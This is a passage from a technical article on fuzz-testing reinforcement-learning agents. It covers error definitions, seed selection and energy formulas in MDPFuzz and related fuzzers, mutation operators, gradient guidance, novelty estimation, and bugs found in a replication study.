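| Method | Errors under one fixed random seed | Errors over repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 79.8 | 588.7 |
| Comparison with harder versions | 71.2 | 553.2 |
| "Same action" rule | 40.3 | not tested |

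Comparison with harder versions found 89% of the errors under one random seed and 94% over repeated runs. The "same action" rule reports an error when the agent succeeds from the harder version but starts with a different action there. Judging a single action again worked poorly, as this rule found only half of the errors even though the team counted just its correct reports.

Highway is the only one of the three tasks with an exact figure, so the share the method finds in the other two is unknown. In Lunar Lander, where the agent was trained with PPO, the team used a search to examine the starts from which the agent failed and found that at least half of the failures were unavoidable. Many of those starts came from a fuzzer that takes up to 25 random actions before the agent takes control, which can leave the lander in a state where failure is unavoidable.

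Gross and colleagues applied the same method to a Cart Pole agent, treating a smaller pole angle as easier, and found over 100 errors. But a smaller angle isn't always easier. A pole that leans 0.05 radians to the right while swinging left at 0.2 radians per second will come almost to rest upright by itself. If the tester sets the angle to zero and leaves the velocity unchanged, the pole will fall to the left unless the agent acts. In a deterministic task, calling the failure an error can still be correct, because a failure from any solvable start is an error. But the tester then needs separate evidence that the start is solvable, which the comparison was supposed to provide.

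### The start at rest on the valley floor

Kang's team and Lin's team disagree about a Mountain Car start. Kang's team says it kept the velocity fixed to avoid invalid inputs "such as starting at the valley bottom with zero velocity". Lin's team considers nearly the same start, at position −0.5 and at rest, the hardest in the range but solvable.

The update equations settle the matter. The valley floor is at x = −π/6, or about −0.524, where cos(3x) = 0 and gravity has no effect along the slope. The engine alone changes the velocity by 0.001 per step, so the car can move off. Suppose the agent first pushes right and from then on always pushes in the direction the car is moving. The approximate course is:

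| Push | From | To | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | −0.52 | −0.24 | 38 |
| left | −0.24 | −1.20 (the wall) | 42 |
| right | −1.20 | 0.50 (the flag) | 39 |

The car reaches the flag after about 120 steps, well within the 200-step limit. The start is also normal, since Gymnasium's default starts are all at rest near the valley floor. Lin's team is right that the start is solvable, and a failure from it is the agent's error.

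Kang's fixed initial velocity excludes starts at rest on the valley floor only if it isn't zero. A nonzero velocity also excludes all of the library's default starts, where the car is at rest, so the 1.1% failure rate applies only to a car that is already moving.

Lin's team also seems to be right that starts near the valley floor are among the hardest, at least for a car at rest. But their TQC agent failed mainly around −0.3, which is an easier start. A car that pushes left and then right from there needs only about 83 steps. Under the equations of the ordinary version, the agent had more than 100 steps to spare, so these failures are clear errors.

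By the same arithmetic, a car at rest at the left wall in Mountain Car needs only 39 steps to reach the flag, about a third as many as from the valley floor, even though the wall is the farthest point from the flag. A metamorphic rule for Mountain Car therefore can't assume that a start nearer the flag is easier.

### When the environment is random

In a random environment, an agent can succeed in one run and fail in the next from the same initial state. The tester can fix the random seed, as Lin's team did, or run the agent many times and estimate how often it fails. Eniser and colleagues define an error for each method. With a fixed seed, a run is an error if the agent fails and some other policy would have succeeded with the same seed. Over repeated runs, an initial state s is an error if the agent's probability of failing from it, P(π, s), is higher than the lowest any policy can achieve,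 P*(s).

An error under a fixed random seed isn't always an error over repeated runs. Suppose a car can take the left lane, where 1% of traffic patterns lead to a crash, or the right lane, where 10% do. The left lane is the better choice, but some random seeds produce a pattern that causes a crash in the left lane and not in the right. If the car takes the left lane under one of those seeds, the tester would record an error even though the agent decided correctly. This seems to be rare in practice. In Lunar Lander, 98% of the errors that the metamorphic comparison found under a fixed random seed were also errors over repeated runs.

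Missed errors are a bigger problem. In Highway, the exact calculation gave 588.7 errors over repeated runs but only 79.8 under one random seed. Most of the difference comes from starts where the agent happened to succeed under the chosen seed but would fail more often than necessary under others. A tester who fixes the seed gets quick, repeatable verdicts but will miss many starts where the agent is unreliable.

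Repeated runs are slower, and the probabilities estimated from them have statistical error. Eniser's team estimated each probability from 50 runs, which is too few to reliably tell a failure probability of 10% from one of 20%. That takes about 200 runs from each start. The program also compares each start with up to 500 harder versions and stops as soon as one has a lower estimate. Even if all of them had the same 10% failure probability, at least one harder version would almost certainly get a lower estimate by chance. It is therefore worth rerunning each reported pair with new random seeds before accepting it as the agent's error.

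Randomness also weakens the second-policy check. A single success by the second policy might be luck, and it shows only that the initial state was solvable under those random events. Betten's team therefore defines a test case as a state together with the random key that determines all later random events, and runs every policy on the same pair.

### Starts outside the training range

An agent may fail from a solvable initial state unlike any it started from in training. Under Pang's definition, this is still an error. Lin's team, who widened the default ranges of three tasks, also attribute all such failures to the agent. A developer might object that an agent can't be expected to handle situations it never trained on.

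The default range of starts is a poor guide to what an agent has practised, because the agent trains on every state it passes through. In Mountain Car, for example, positions around −0.3 lie outside the default range, but a car that starts at rest at −0.47, inside that range, and keeps pushing right will stall at almost exactly −0.3 before rolling back. An agent trained from the default starts has probably been at rest near −0.3 many times, so the objection is weak there.

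It matters more in Cart Pole, where the cart can start much further from the centre under Lin's range than under the default. An agent that balances well may seldom drift that far. A tester can record the states the agent visits in a few thousand ordinary episodes and check whether any are close to the failing start. Failures near visited states suggest that the agent didn't learn something it should have. Other failures are still errors if the start is solvable, but the tester should count them separately, because their importance depends on whether the agent will have to start there in use.

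## Choosing which seed to mutate and which mutants to keep

In each round, a fuzzer chooses a seed to mutate. If the agent passes from the mutated start, the fuzzer also decides whether to keep that start as a new seed. MDPFuzz bases both decisions mainly on the return. Both rules are black-box, so they work on any policy.

### Filling the pool

MDPFuzz begins by sampling random initial states. Pang and colleagues let it sample for two hours before each 12-hour run, and hardly any of the sampled states made an agent fail. For the CARLA agent trained by reinforcement learning, sampling produced only one failure.

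Other teams fix the number of seeds instead. Kang and colleagues used 10,000 for Mountain Car but only 1,000 for BipedalWalker and 100 for CARLA, where each episode takes far longer. A large pool covers the range more evenly but delays the first mutation. If only Mountain Car's starting position varies, from −0.6 to −0.4, 100 random seeds are already 0.002 apart on average, so thousands more add little. With many variables, the same number of seeds leaves large gaps.

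### Energy and the choice of a seed

MDPFuzz gives each seed an energy, which measures how strongly the return reacts to a small change of the start:

E = |r − r′| / ‖Δ‖

Here r is the return from the seed, Δ is a small random change to the seed, r′ is the return from the changed start, and ‖Δ‖ is the length of the change. Since the fuzzer already has r, it needs one extra episode to get r′. It then picks seed i with a probability equal to that seed's share of the total energy:

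P(i) = Eᵢ / (E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ)

Pang's team reasons that a sensitive seed is more likely to produce varied behaviour when mutated. The formula takes the absolute difference in return, so rises and falls count equally. A seed with an excellent return that drops sharply after a small change to the seed is therefore more likely to be chosen than one with a terrible return that hardly changes.

*Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* gives the energy as |r − r′|, without the division. If every change has the same length, both versions give the same probabilities. Otherwise the probabilities can differ a lot, as in this invented Mountain Car example, where all three seeds start at rest and the fuzzer changes only the position.

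| Seed | Position | Return | Length of change | Return after change | Energy | Chance of selection | Chance without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.58 | −117 | 0.010 | −119 | 200 | 10% | 14% |
| B | −0.51 | −124 | 0.005 | −130 | 1,200 | 60% | 43% |
| C | −0.43 | −152 | 0.010 | −158 | 600 | 30% | 43% |

Returns of this size are realistic. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, trained a Mountain Car agent with double DQN, a variant of DQN that reduces the overestimation of Q-values. The agent's return averaged −129.8, and it reached the flag in 99 of 100 episodes.

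Suppose the fuzzer draws seed B and moves it by 0.02, to −0.49. The agent reaches the flag in 137 steps, so the return is −137. Because this is below B's −124, the fuzzer keeps the new start as seed D. It then runs one more episode from a start 0.004 away and gets −145, which gives D an energy of 8 / 0.004 = 2,000. The total energy is now 4,000, so D has a 50% chance of being the next seed, B has 30%, C 15% and A 5%. If the mutant's return had been −121, the fuzzer would have kept it only if the episode was novel.

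A single extra episode gives only a rough estimate of sensitivity. Mountain Car's returns are whole numbers, so a very small change often doesn't affect them. The energy is then 0, and the fuzzer will never choose that seed. But if a change of 0.0005 happens to make the car take one extra step, the energy is 2,000, the same as D's. A tester can reduce this problem by making the change large enough to alter most returns by several steps, or by averaging over several changes, which requires more episodes.

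Randomness in the environment distorts the energy in a similar way. If returns from the same start vary by 5 from run to run, a change of length 0.01 can produce an energy of 500 by chance alone. Fixing the random seed removes this effect.

### Keeping or dropping the mutant

If the agent fails from the mutated start, MDPFuzz stores that start in its list of results and doesn't mutate it again. If the agent passes, the fuzzer keeps the start when at least one of these conditions holds:

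- its return is lower than its parent's;
- its episode is novel, according to a statistical estimate of how likely such a sequence of states was, given the earlier ones.

The fuzzer compares a mutant's return only with its parent's. In the example, it would drop a mutant of seed C with a return of −145 because C's return is −152, even though it kept D with −137. This lets it search for lower returns from many seeds at once, including those where the agent does well.

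A fuzzer can follow falling returns towards a failure when the agent's performance gets worse gradually. In Mountain Car, a start close to a failing one may pass with only a few steps to spare. A fuzzer that keeps each mutant that lowers the return can reach the failing start through several small mutations, none of which would have been enough alone. Pang's team lets testers define failure in other ways, as long as failures earn reasonably low returns.

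Lin and colleagues found that their TQC agent for Mountain Car earned low returns from starts surrounding the ones where it failed. MDPFuzz concentrated its tests on a matching ring-shaped region. This guidance reduced the number of tests needed to find the first failure to 96 on average, compared with 2,177 for random testing. However, counting the 2,000 passing starts in its initial pool, MDPFuzz needed about 2,100 episodes, hardly fewer than random testing.

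### Results on five models

Pang's team ran MDPFuzz for 12 hours on each of five models and repeated each run three times. None of the models was a DQN agent. The table gives the averages.

| Task | Model | Mutated starts | Failures | Failures per 1,000 mutated starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA driving | reinforcement learning | 3,477 | 161.7 | 46.5 |
| CARLA driving | imitation learning (trained to copy an expert) | 3,167 | 88.0 | 27.8 |
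| BipedalWalker | TQC | 6,602 | 124.0 | 18.8 |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 45 networks trained on labelled examples | 161,543 | 135.7 | 0.84 |
| Coop Navi, three agents sharing a space | multi-agent reinforcement learning | 531,200 | 80.7 | 0.15 |

MDPFuzz found between 81 and 162 failures per run in every task, although the number of mutated starts varied more than a hundredfold. Some failures may be near-copies of one another, since the fuzzer can mutate the same seed many times. The Coop Navi figures are also doubtful because of two bugs described below.

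The experiment had no random-testing baseline, so it can't show how much the selection and retention rules contributed. The replication study added one, and MDPFuzz found more failures than random testing in six of seven tasks.

The best evidence for a DQN agent comes from Kang's 12-hour runs on Mountain Car, where MDPFuzz found 5,861 distinct valid failures and random testing found 5,731, a difference of about 2%. A larger share of MDPFuzz's tests produced such failures (1.31% versus 0.91%), but it completed fewer tests in the same time (446,376 versus 626,885).

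The extra episodes that MDPFuzz runs to calculate energies could explain much of the difference in speed. Each kept mutant needs one extra episode, so a fuzzer that keeps 40% of its mutants runs 1.4 episodes per test and completes about 29% fewer tests. Kang's team measured the same gap but didn't report how many mutants MDPFuzz kept. Calculating energies also doubles the number of episodes needed to fill the initial pool.

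A tester could avoid most of the extra episodes by estimating energy from the mutation itself. Seed D lies 0.02 from its parent and its return is 13 lower, which gives an estimated energy of 13 / 0.02 = 650 without another run. This estimate is coarser than MDPFuzz's because it covers a longer distance.

### When every passing episode earns the same return

In Cart Pole, the agent earns 1 for every step, so every episode that reaches the 500-step limit has a return of exactly 500. If the agent also passes from the slightly changed start, the energy is

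E = |500 − 500| / ‖Δ‖ = 0

When this happens for every seed, the total energy is also 0 and the selection probabilities become 0/0. According to the replication study, the original MDPFuzz code then stops with an error. The retention rule has the same weakness, because a return below 500 means that the agent has failed. No passing mutant can therefore have a lower return than its parent, and new seeds can enter the pool only through novelty.

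A simple fix is to add a small constant to each energy, or to choose seeds with equal probability whenever the total is 0. This prevents the error but gives the fuzzer no guidance about which seeds to mutate.

CureFuzz, a black-box fuzzer presented by He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, uses a different energy that is always above zero:

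E = e^(−αr) + e^(βi) + γd

In this formula, r is the return, i is the novelty of the episode, and d is the distance between the final states of the seed's episode and an episode from a slightly changed start. The tester sets the weights α, β and γ. In Cart Pole, the return term is the same for every passing seed, so novelty and the distance between final states determine which seeds the fuzzer favors.

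The exponentials make the scale of the returns important. With unscaled Mountain Car returns and α = 1, the return term for seed C would be e²⁸ (more than a trillion) times as large as for seed B, and the fuzzer would almost always choose C. Lin's team scaled the returns to between 0 and 1 and set α = 5, β = 0.01 and γ = 1. The return term then lies between 0.007 and 1, while the novelty term is at least 1. This keeps seeds with good returns in use, but it also makes the preference for bad returns weak. If two seeds are equally novel and have the same d, the fuzzer is at most about twice as likely to choose the one with the worst possible return as the one with the best.

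Delta, the fuzzer in *Learning from the Test*, compares the tested agent with a "challenger" agent trained on the tested agent's recorded episodes. A seed's energy combines the novelty of its episode, how much more reward the challenger earned, and how little the two agents' paths overlap. A start that is hard for both agents gets no extra energy just because the return is low. Delta keeps a mutant if the challenger earned more reward, if the novelty is above the pool's average, or if the overlap is below the pool's average. These averages change as the pool grows, so the tester doesn't have to choose fixed thresholds.

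In two hours, Delta found an average of 3,752 starts from which the challenger earned a higher return than the double DQN agent in Mountain Car. Most testers would not count all of these as failures, since they include starts where the agent reaches the flag one step later than the challenger. In Cart Pole, both agents earn 500 if they both pass, so only novelty and the difference between their paths can guide the search.

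### Local traps and empty pools

Even where returns vary, a fuzzer that follows them downwards can get stuck before it finds a failure. Kang's team warns that MDPFuzz's preference for sensitive seeds may trap it in local optima. Suppose the descendants of seed D reach a return of −170 at position −0.485, and the return improves in both directions from there. The agent still passes, and the fuzzer drops every nearby mutant unless it is novel. But the return changes steeply around this point, so the seed there can have a high energy and the fuzzer will keep choosing it. MDPFuzz calculates a seed's energy only when the seed enters the pool, so even 500 unsuccessful mutations would not lower it.

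Low returns can also lead the search to the wrong region. In Lunar Lander, Lin's PPO agent earned low returns for some safe landings, and MDPFuzz seemed to favour the middle of the range, while the failures were in the lower right.

Some fuzzers remove seeds to avoid wasting time on them, but this can end the search early. In Kang's experiments, CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz (which cuts off episodes resembling earlier ones) had 12 hours to run but ran out of seeds within four hours on Mountain Car and within eight on BipedalWalker. On BipedalWalker, CureFuzz started with 1,000 seeds and found 1,000 failures, with almost no variation across five runs. This suggests that the implementation discarded each seed after one failure, although the published algorithm contains no such step.

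MDPFuzz ran out of seeds in one experiment, when Pang's team switched off the novelty condition on ACAS Xu. It found hardly any new failures after four hours and soon stopped because no remaining seed led to a lower return. With the condition on, it found 37 more failures in the next eight hours. In the replication, however, the version without the condition found more failures on this task. The published version of MDPFuzz never removes a seed, so the code that ran out of seeds must have been different.

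A tester can guard against both problems by lowering a seed's energy each time mutating it fails to produce a useful mutant, and by spending a fixed share of the tests, say 10%, on new random starts. The random starts help the search move on when it is stuck and keep the pool from emptying. Their results, if recorded separately, also give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate.

### Two bugs in the seed pool

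The team behind the replication study reviewed the original MDPFuzz code and found two serious bugs in its Coop Navi test.

One bug was that the program saved a reference to each initial state in the pool instead of a copy. The environment updated the same object in memory as the episode ran, so by the end the pool held the final state. Mutating that state gave the agents a start in which they had already finished the task or collided, so the episode was likely to be very short.

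The other bug affected the energies of the initial pool. The program calculated a slightly changed start for each seed but ran the stored state again instead of resetting the environment to the new start. With a correct pool, both runs would have used the same start, and every energy would have been 0. The storage bug hid the problem by changing the stored state between the two runs.

After the team fixed both bugs, the fuzzer ran less than half as many tests in the same time. The unfixed code gave results consistent with those Pang's team had published, which suggests that the original experiments also had the bugs. Many of the 531,200 mutated starts in the Coop Navi row may therefore have been close to the end of an episode.

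Neither bug stops the program, and the fuzzer still reports failures. A tester can catch them with a few checks:

- **Check that every seed is an allowed start.** In Mountain Car, a seed saved after a successful episode would have a position of 0.5 or more, far outside the default range.
- **Compare episode lengths.** If random starts take about 130 steps and mutants take only one or two, the mutants probably come from final states.
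- **Run some seeds again.** In a deterministic environment, each should give exactly the return recorded for it.
- **Read the state back after each reset.** It should match the start that the fuzzer requested, including the small change used to calculate the energy.
- **Count the zero energies.** A few are normal in Mountain Car, but if all of them are 0, the changed starts are probably not being run.

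Testers can use the replication team's Python package, a rewrite of MDPFuzz, instead of repairing the original code. Its PyPI page, *Replicate of MDPFuzz*, lists functions for fuzzing with or without novelty guidance and for random testing.

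## Mutating an initial state

A fuzzer uses a rule called the mutation operator to change the seed it has chosen. The operator determines which initial states the fuzzer can reach from its pool and how many mutations it needs to reach them.

### Numbers and categories

For continuous variables, the usual operator adds a small random number. Delta, the fuzzer by He and colleagues, adds such a number to each of Cart Pole's four variables. Drawing the numbers from a normal distribution centred on zero makes most changes small and a few much larger.

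Other variables don't allow a small change. In Taxi, the agent drives across a grid, picks up a passenger and drops them off at a destination. The operator in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* moves the taxi, moves the passenger or changes the destination. On the study's 18-by-13 grid, one change can lengthen a trip from two squares to twenty. A tester who wants smaller steps could move the taxi only to a neighbouring square.

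In BipedalWalker, the initial state describes the ground the robot has to cross, and a mutation might replace a flat stretch with a stump or a pit. If the program numbers the ground types from 0 to 3, the gap between two numbers doesn't measure how different the types are, so the mutation operator should pick the new type at random instead of adding noise to the number.

An initial state in CARLA mixes both kinds. In the experiments by Kang and colleagues, it has 66 numbers describing the route's endpoints, the weather, the tested car's state and the positions of other vehicles. The mutation operator needs a suitable rule for each.

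Mutating an existing start can also be faster than generating a random one. The replication study found this in the aircraft task ACAS Xu, where the time spent generating random starts slowed random testing down.

### Changing one variable or all of them

Kang's team mutated only the position in Mountain Car, but all 15 variables in BipedalWalker and 63 of the 66 in CARLA. If the operator adds noise with standard deviation σ to each of m variables, the mutant's distance from its parent is about σ√m, so mutating 63 variables moves it about eight times as far as mutating one. To keep the distance the same, the tester can divide σ by √m.

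Changing one variable at a time makes it clear which variable affected the return, but one change may not be enough to reach a nearby failure. The invented Mountain Car agent from earlier fails only at positions between −0.32 and −0.28 and velocities within 0.0007 of zero. If the seed is (−0.34, 0.002), changing only the position leaves the car too fast to fail, and changing only the velocity leaves it too far left. The fuzzer needs two mutations, and it can make the second only if it kept the first mutant. An operator that changes both variables can reach the failure in one mutation.

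### Scaling the noise

The variables in an initial state often have very different ranges, so the same noise can be tiny for one and huge for another. The table shows how large noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 would be relative to the Cart Pole range set by Lin and colleagues.

| Variable | Width of the range | Noise as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| cart position | 1.8 | 3% |
| cart velocity | 0.6 | 8% |
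| pole angle | 0.105 | 48% |
| pole angular velocity | 0.070 | 72% |

Mutants would stay close to their parents in position but have almost random angular velocities. Scaling the noise by each variable's range avoids this:

sᵢ′ = sᵢ + σ (highᵢ − lowᵢ) zᵢ

Here zᵢ is a random number from the standard normal distribution. In Lin's Mountain Car range, σ = 0.02 gives a standard deviation of 0.02 for the position and 0.002 for the velocity.

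The same scaling should apply to the length ‖Δ‖ in MDPFuzz's energy formula. Without it, a velocity change of 0.002 counts as one-tenth the length of a position change of 0.02, although each is 2% of its range. If each change lowers the return by 6, the energy is 3,000 for the velocity change and 300 for the position change.

### Mutants outside the range

Noise sometimes pushes a variable past its bound. The fuzzer can clip the value to the bound or reject it and draw again.

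Clipping is simple, but it makes mutants pile up on the edges of the range. If a seed has velocity 0.049, noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 would put 31% of its mutants at exactly 0.05. If a seed is in a corner of the Mountain Car range, the noise pushes both variables outwards in a quarter of its mutants, and clipping makes those mutants identical to the seed.

Whether the pile-up at the edges is harmful depends on where the agent fails. Lin's team considers the corners the hardest starts in Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Humanoid, so extra tests there may be useful. In Mountain Car, their agent failed near (−0.3, 0), well inside the range, so tests on the edges would mostly be wasted. The team did clip the out-of-range starts produced by a generative model, one of the methods it compared with its own.

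Rejection keeps mutants off the edges of the range, but discarding a whole mutant for one out-of-range value becomes wasteful when there are many variables. With σ = 0.02 and seeds spread evenly over the range, each variable leaves its range about 1.6% of the time. For Humanoid's 47 variables, 53% of mutants would have at least one value out of bounds. The check comes before the run, so no episode is lost, but redrawing only the out-of-range variable is simpler.

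### Choosing the size of the step

The steps need to be large enough to noticeably change the agent's behavior, but not so large that the seed no longer matters and fuzzing amounts to random testing. The next table gives the chance that a single mutant of the seed (−0.34, 0.002) lands in the invented agent's failing region.

| σ, as a share of each range | Chance of hitting the failing region |
|---|---|
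| 0.5% | less than 1 in a million |
| 1% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 0.1% |
| random testing | 0.056% |

At the best of these settings, a mutant is almost 50 times as likely to fail as a random start. But the best setting depends on the seed's distance from the failing region, and the tester doesn't know that distance. A step size that works for this seed would be too small for a seed on the other side of the valley.

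Small steps can still reach a failing state if the agent's return falls along the way, but not otherwise. One option is to draw σ anew for each mutation, for example from 0.5%, 2% and 8%. The fuzzer can then search near a promising seed with small steps and look for new regions with large ones.

A tester can check σ by comparing the returns of mutants with those of their parents. If most mutants in Mountain Car take exactly as many steps as their parents, σ is probably too small. If mutants' returns differ from their parents' by at least as much as the returns of random starts do, σ is too large.

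Mutation doesn't always help, even when failures are clustered. In the replication study, MDPFuzz did no better than random testing on Lunar Lander, where the agent failed from about 0.5% of starts. The team suspected that the failures were spread evenly, which would give a fuzzer no pattern to exploit. But when they ran the agent from four million evenly spaced starts, they found that the failures were unevenly spread, with a dense cluster in the lower right of the range. They concluded that the mutation search had a limitation but didn't investigate it further. Possible causes include the step size and misleading returns, which Lin's team saw in the same task.

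### Mutants identical to their parents

The BipedalWalker operator in the original MDPFuzz code was faulty because the lines meant to make each mutant differ from its parent were commented out. The replication team found that about 20% of mutations changed nothing as a result.

An operator that changes each variable with a fixed probability can easily produce such a rate of unchanged states. If each of 15 variables has a 10% chance of changing, the chance that none changes is 0.9¹⁵, or 21%.

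In a deterministic environment, an unchanged mutant repeats its parent's episode and gives the fuzzer no new information. Removing these mutants would leave room for 25% more useful tests in the same budget. But when the team restored the check for unchanged mutants, the results for BipedalWalker didn't noticeably change. They ran each version only three times, so they could have missed a modest gain. The original environment was also random, so running the same start twice could give different outcomes. The agent might then fail by chance on an unchanged mutant, and the fuzzer would record a failure from a start where the agent had just passed.

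A tester can check for unchanged mutants without running the agent, by mutating one seed 1,000 times and counting how many results equal the original. If 20% of mutants are unchanged, even 20 mutations would produce at least one of them about 99% of the time. The comparison should come after any clipping or rounding, because those steps can also undo a change. If the count is above zero, the operator can draw again until the mutant differs from the seed.

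The same check is worth running on the small changes MDPFuzz uses to calculate energy, because a change of length zero makes the formula divide by zero.

### Using the Q-network to choose a direction

The mutations so far have gone in random directions, but a tester with access to a DQN agent's network can calculate a direction instead. Training uses backpropagation to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the network's output, and the same method works for each input. Since the input is the state, the resulting gradient shows how a small change to the initial state would affect a Q-value.

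DRLFuzz, the fuzzer by Wan and colleagues, mutates seeds this way. According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, it looks for starts with a large temporal-difference error:

δ(s) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Training a DQN agent is meant to close this gap, δ. A table in the same survey describes δ as the difference between the Q-values of states, which is nearly the same thing because δ compares two successive states after accounting for the reward.

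A basic gradient mutation, which may differ in detail from DRLFuzz's own rule, moves the start in the direction that increases the size of δ fastest:

s_new = s + η ∇|δ(s)| / ‖∇|δ(s)|‖

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the initial state, and η is the step length. Each variable is measured as a fraction of its range.

Suppose the seed in Mountain Car is (−0.50, 0). The network's highest Q-value there is −66.9, for a push right. After that push, the highest Q-value in the next state is −66.0. With γ = 0.99, the error is

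δ = −1 + 0.99 × (−66.0) − (−66.9) = 0.56

Suppose also that δ rises by 0.12 when the position increases by 1% of its range, and falls by 0.16 when the velocity increases by 1% of its range. The gradient is then (0.12, −0.16) per 1%, with length 0.20. Dividing by the length gives the direction (0.6, −0.8). A step of η = 2% therefore raises the position by 1.2% of its range and lowers the velocity by 1.6% of its range. With Lin's ranges, these changes are +0.012 and −0.0016, so the mutant is (−0.488, −0.0016). If the slope stays the same, δ rises to 0.96 at the mutant.

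Calculating the gradient takes one step of the environment and a pass through the network, far less computation than a full episode. However, changing the initial state also changes the next state, which the program can account for in Mountain Car because the update equations are known. With a simulator whose equations are hidden, the tester has to either run the first step from several slightly different initial states or treat the next state's estimate as fixed, which gives a less accurate gradient.

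A calculated direction is most useful when there are many variables. With two variables, half of all random steps increase δ anyway, and on average 64% of a step's length lies along the gradient, compared with about 12% with 47 variables. But the gradient always points the same way from a given seed, so a fuzzer that followed it alone would produce the same mutant every time. Adding random noise to the step makes the mutants vary.

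### DRLFuzz and its results

According to the survey, DRLFuzz gives priority to seeds that led to new coverage and earned low returns. It keeps a mutant if the mutant's coverage vector, a list of numbers recording what the test exercised, differs enough from those of the existing seeds. The survey's examples of tasks used in this line of work are Flappy Bird, Catcher and Pong.

In tests by Wan's team, DRLFuzz found 60% more failed cases than random search, and its failed cases were 4.6% to 14.1% more diverse, as measured by the average distance between pairs of cases. The team then used the failed cases to fine-tune the agents.

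These figures are for the whole fuzzer, including its seed rules, so they don't show how much the gradient contributed. Black-box fuzzers have achieved gains of a similar size. Kang's team found that MDPFuzz produced 49% more distinct valid failures than random testing on BipedalWalker (with a TQC agent) and 85% more on CARLA (with a PPO agent). The tasks, agents and budgets differ too much for a direct comparison. Neither Kang's study nor Lin's included DRLFuzz, although two researchers on Lin's study had worked on the tool.

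A higher mean pairwise distance doesn't necessarily indicate more kinds of failure. A set made up of two tight clusters at opposite ends of the range can score higher than a set spread evenly across it.

AgentFuzz, the workshop paper by Li and colleagues, was an early version of this line of work. Kang and colleagues don't mention gradients when they describe it, so results for DRLFuzz may not hold for AgentFuzz.

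### Where the gradient can mislead

The gradient describes the network's estimate at the initial state, but whether the agent fails depends on everything it does afterwards. The estimate may also be wrong at exactly the initial states where the agent fails.

The problem is clearest for a simpler method that moves the start towards lower Q-values. From (−0.3, 0), the area where Lin's TQC agent failed, a good policy needs about 83 steps to reach the flag, which corresponds to a Q-value of −56.6. A DQN agent's network might learn that value even though the agent makes a mistake along the way and never reaches the flag. The failing start would then look easier than the valley floor, which takes about 120 steps and has a Q-value of about −70. The search would therefore move towards the valley floor, where the agent passes.

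The temporal-difference error is a better guide because it looks for inconsistency instead of pessimism. But the error at the start is only one part of the total. If G is the discounted reward that the agent actually earns, the errors along the episode add up to the gap between G and the first estimate:

G − Q(s₀, a₀) = δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …

If we ignore the step limit, a car that never reaches the flag earns −100, so the gap at (−0.3, 0) is −43.4. If every step had the same error, each error would be only −0.43. That is smaller in size than the 0.56 in the worked example, where the car passes after about 110 steps. The error could also be zero at the start and large 50 steps later, where the agent makes its mistake. The gradient at the start would then give no information about that later error.

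In other tasks, the gradient is for something the tester can't set. In Lunar Lander, the tester sets an initial force, but the network receives the resulting position and speed, so the program needs a further calculation to turn a gradient for the speed into a change of force. If a DQN agent reads the screen, the gradient is for individual pixels, and following it may produce an image that the game could never show. Categories such as ground types have no gradient.

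A fuzzer can use the Q-values more reliably after the episode, when it can compare them with the actual rewards. If the network estimated −66.9 at the start but the car took 161 steps, the discounted reward was −80.2, a shortfall of 13.3. The agent passed, but it did much worse than its network predicted, which makes the start a promising seed. DQN agents tend to overestimate Q-values, so the tester should compare each shortfall with the average for the pool. The comparison requires no extra episodes, since the fuzzer has to run each mutant anyway.

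## Guiding the search towards behaviour not yet seen

A fuzzer that keeps only mutants that lower the return runs most of its tests near starts where the agent already does badly. It can miss a failing region if the returns around it are good. Many fuzzers therefore also keep a mutant when the agent behaves in a way not seen in earlier episodes, even if the return stayed the same or rose.

Suppose the Mountain Car pool contains seed D from the earlier example, (−0.49, 0). From there the car goes right, then left, then right again, and reaches the flag in 137 steps. A large mutation moves the start to (−0.36, 0), from which the car goes left first and needs only 92 steps. A fuzzer guided by the return alone would drop this mutant, because the return rose from −137 to −92. But if the car goes right first from every other seed, the mutant is the only start from which it goes left first. The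 mutant is also close to −0.3, where Lin's TQC agent failed, so a few small mutations might turn it into a failing start.

Each start kept because it led to an unfamiliar episode enlarges the pool and leaves fewer tests for the other seeds, so keeping it helps only if unfamiliar episodes are more likely to lead to failures. That is plausible, because a network tends to make its worst estimates for states that were rare in its training. But an episode that is new to the fuzzer may have occurred thousands of times while the agent was being trained.

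### How MDPFuzz measures novelty

Pang and colleagues rejected the obvious measure of novelty, the distance between the new episode's states and those of the most similar earlier episode, because it takes longer to compute as more episodes are stored. For their CARLA agent, with 100 states of 17 numbers per episode, comparing one new episode with 1,000 stored ones took 54 seconds. Their own method took 0.25 seconds however many episodes they had stored. Much of the 54 seconds was probably due to the programming, though, because comparing the episodes state by state takes 1.7 million subtractions, which optimised code can do in a fraction of a second.

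MDPFuzz instead estimates a probability density, which is high where earlier episodes are common and low where they are rare. A low density means that the episode is new. Estimating this directly would be hopeless, because a CARLA episode consists of 1,700 numbers. The Markov property makes it manageable, because the density of the whole sequence then splits into a product:

p(s₀, s₁, …, s_T) = p(s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(s_T | s_T₋₁)

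Each conditional density is the density of a pair of successive states divided by the density of the first:

p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ) = p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ)

The fuzzer therefore needs only two models, one for single states and one for pairs. In CARLA they deal with 17 and 34 numbers. Both are Gaussian mixture models, which describe a distribution as a weighted sum of K bell curves:

p(s) = φ₁N(s; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + φ_K N(s; μ_K, Σ_K)

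Here φ is the weight of a curve, μ its centre and Σ its spread. Pang's team used ten curves in each model.

### Three states with numbers

In a hypothetical driving task, the state is a single number, the car's distance in metres to the right of the lane's centre, recorded once a second. In earlier episodes, this distance averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between consecutive distances was 0.9. Each model has one bell curve instead of ten to keep the arithmetic short. The table compares an episode of steady driving with one in which the car swerves.

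| | Steady: 0, 0.1, 0.2 | Swerve: 0, 0.1, 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| p(s₀, s₁) | 0.356 | 0.356 |
| p(s₁) | 0.397 | 0.397 |
| p(s₁, s₂) | 0.352 | 0.0019 |
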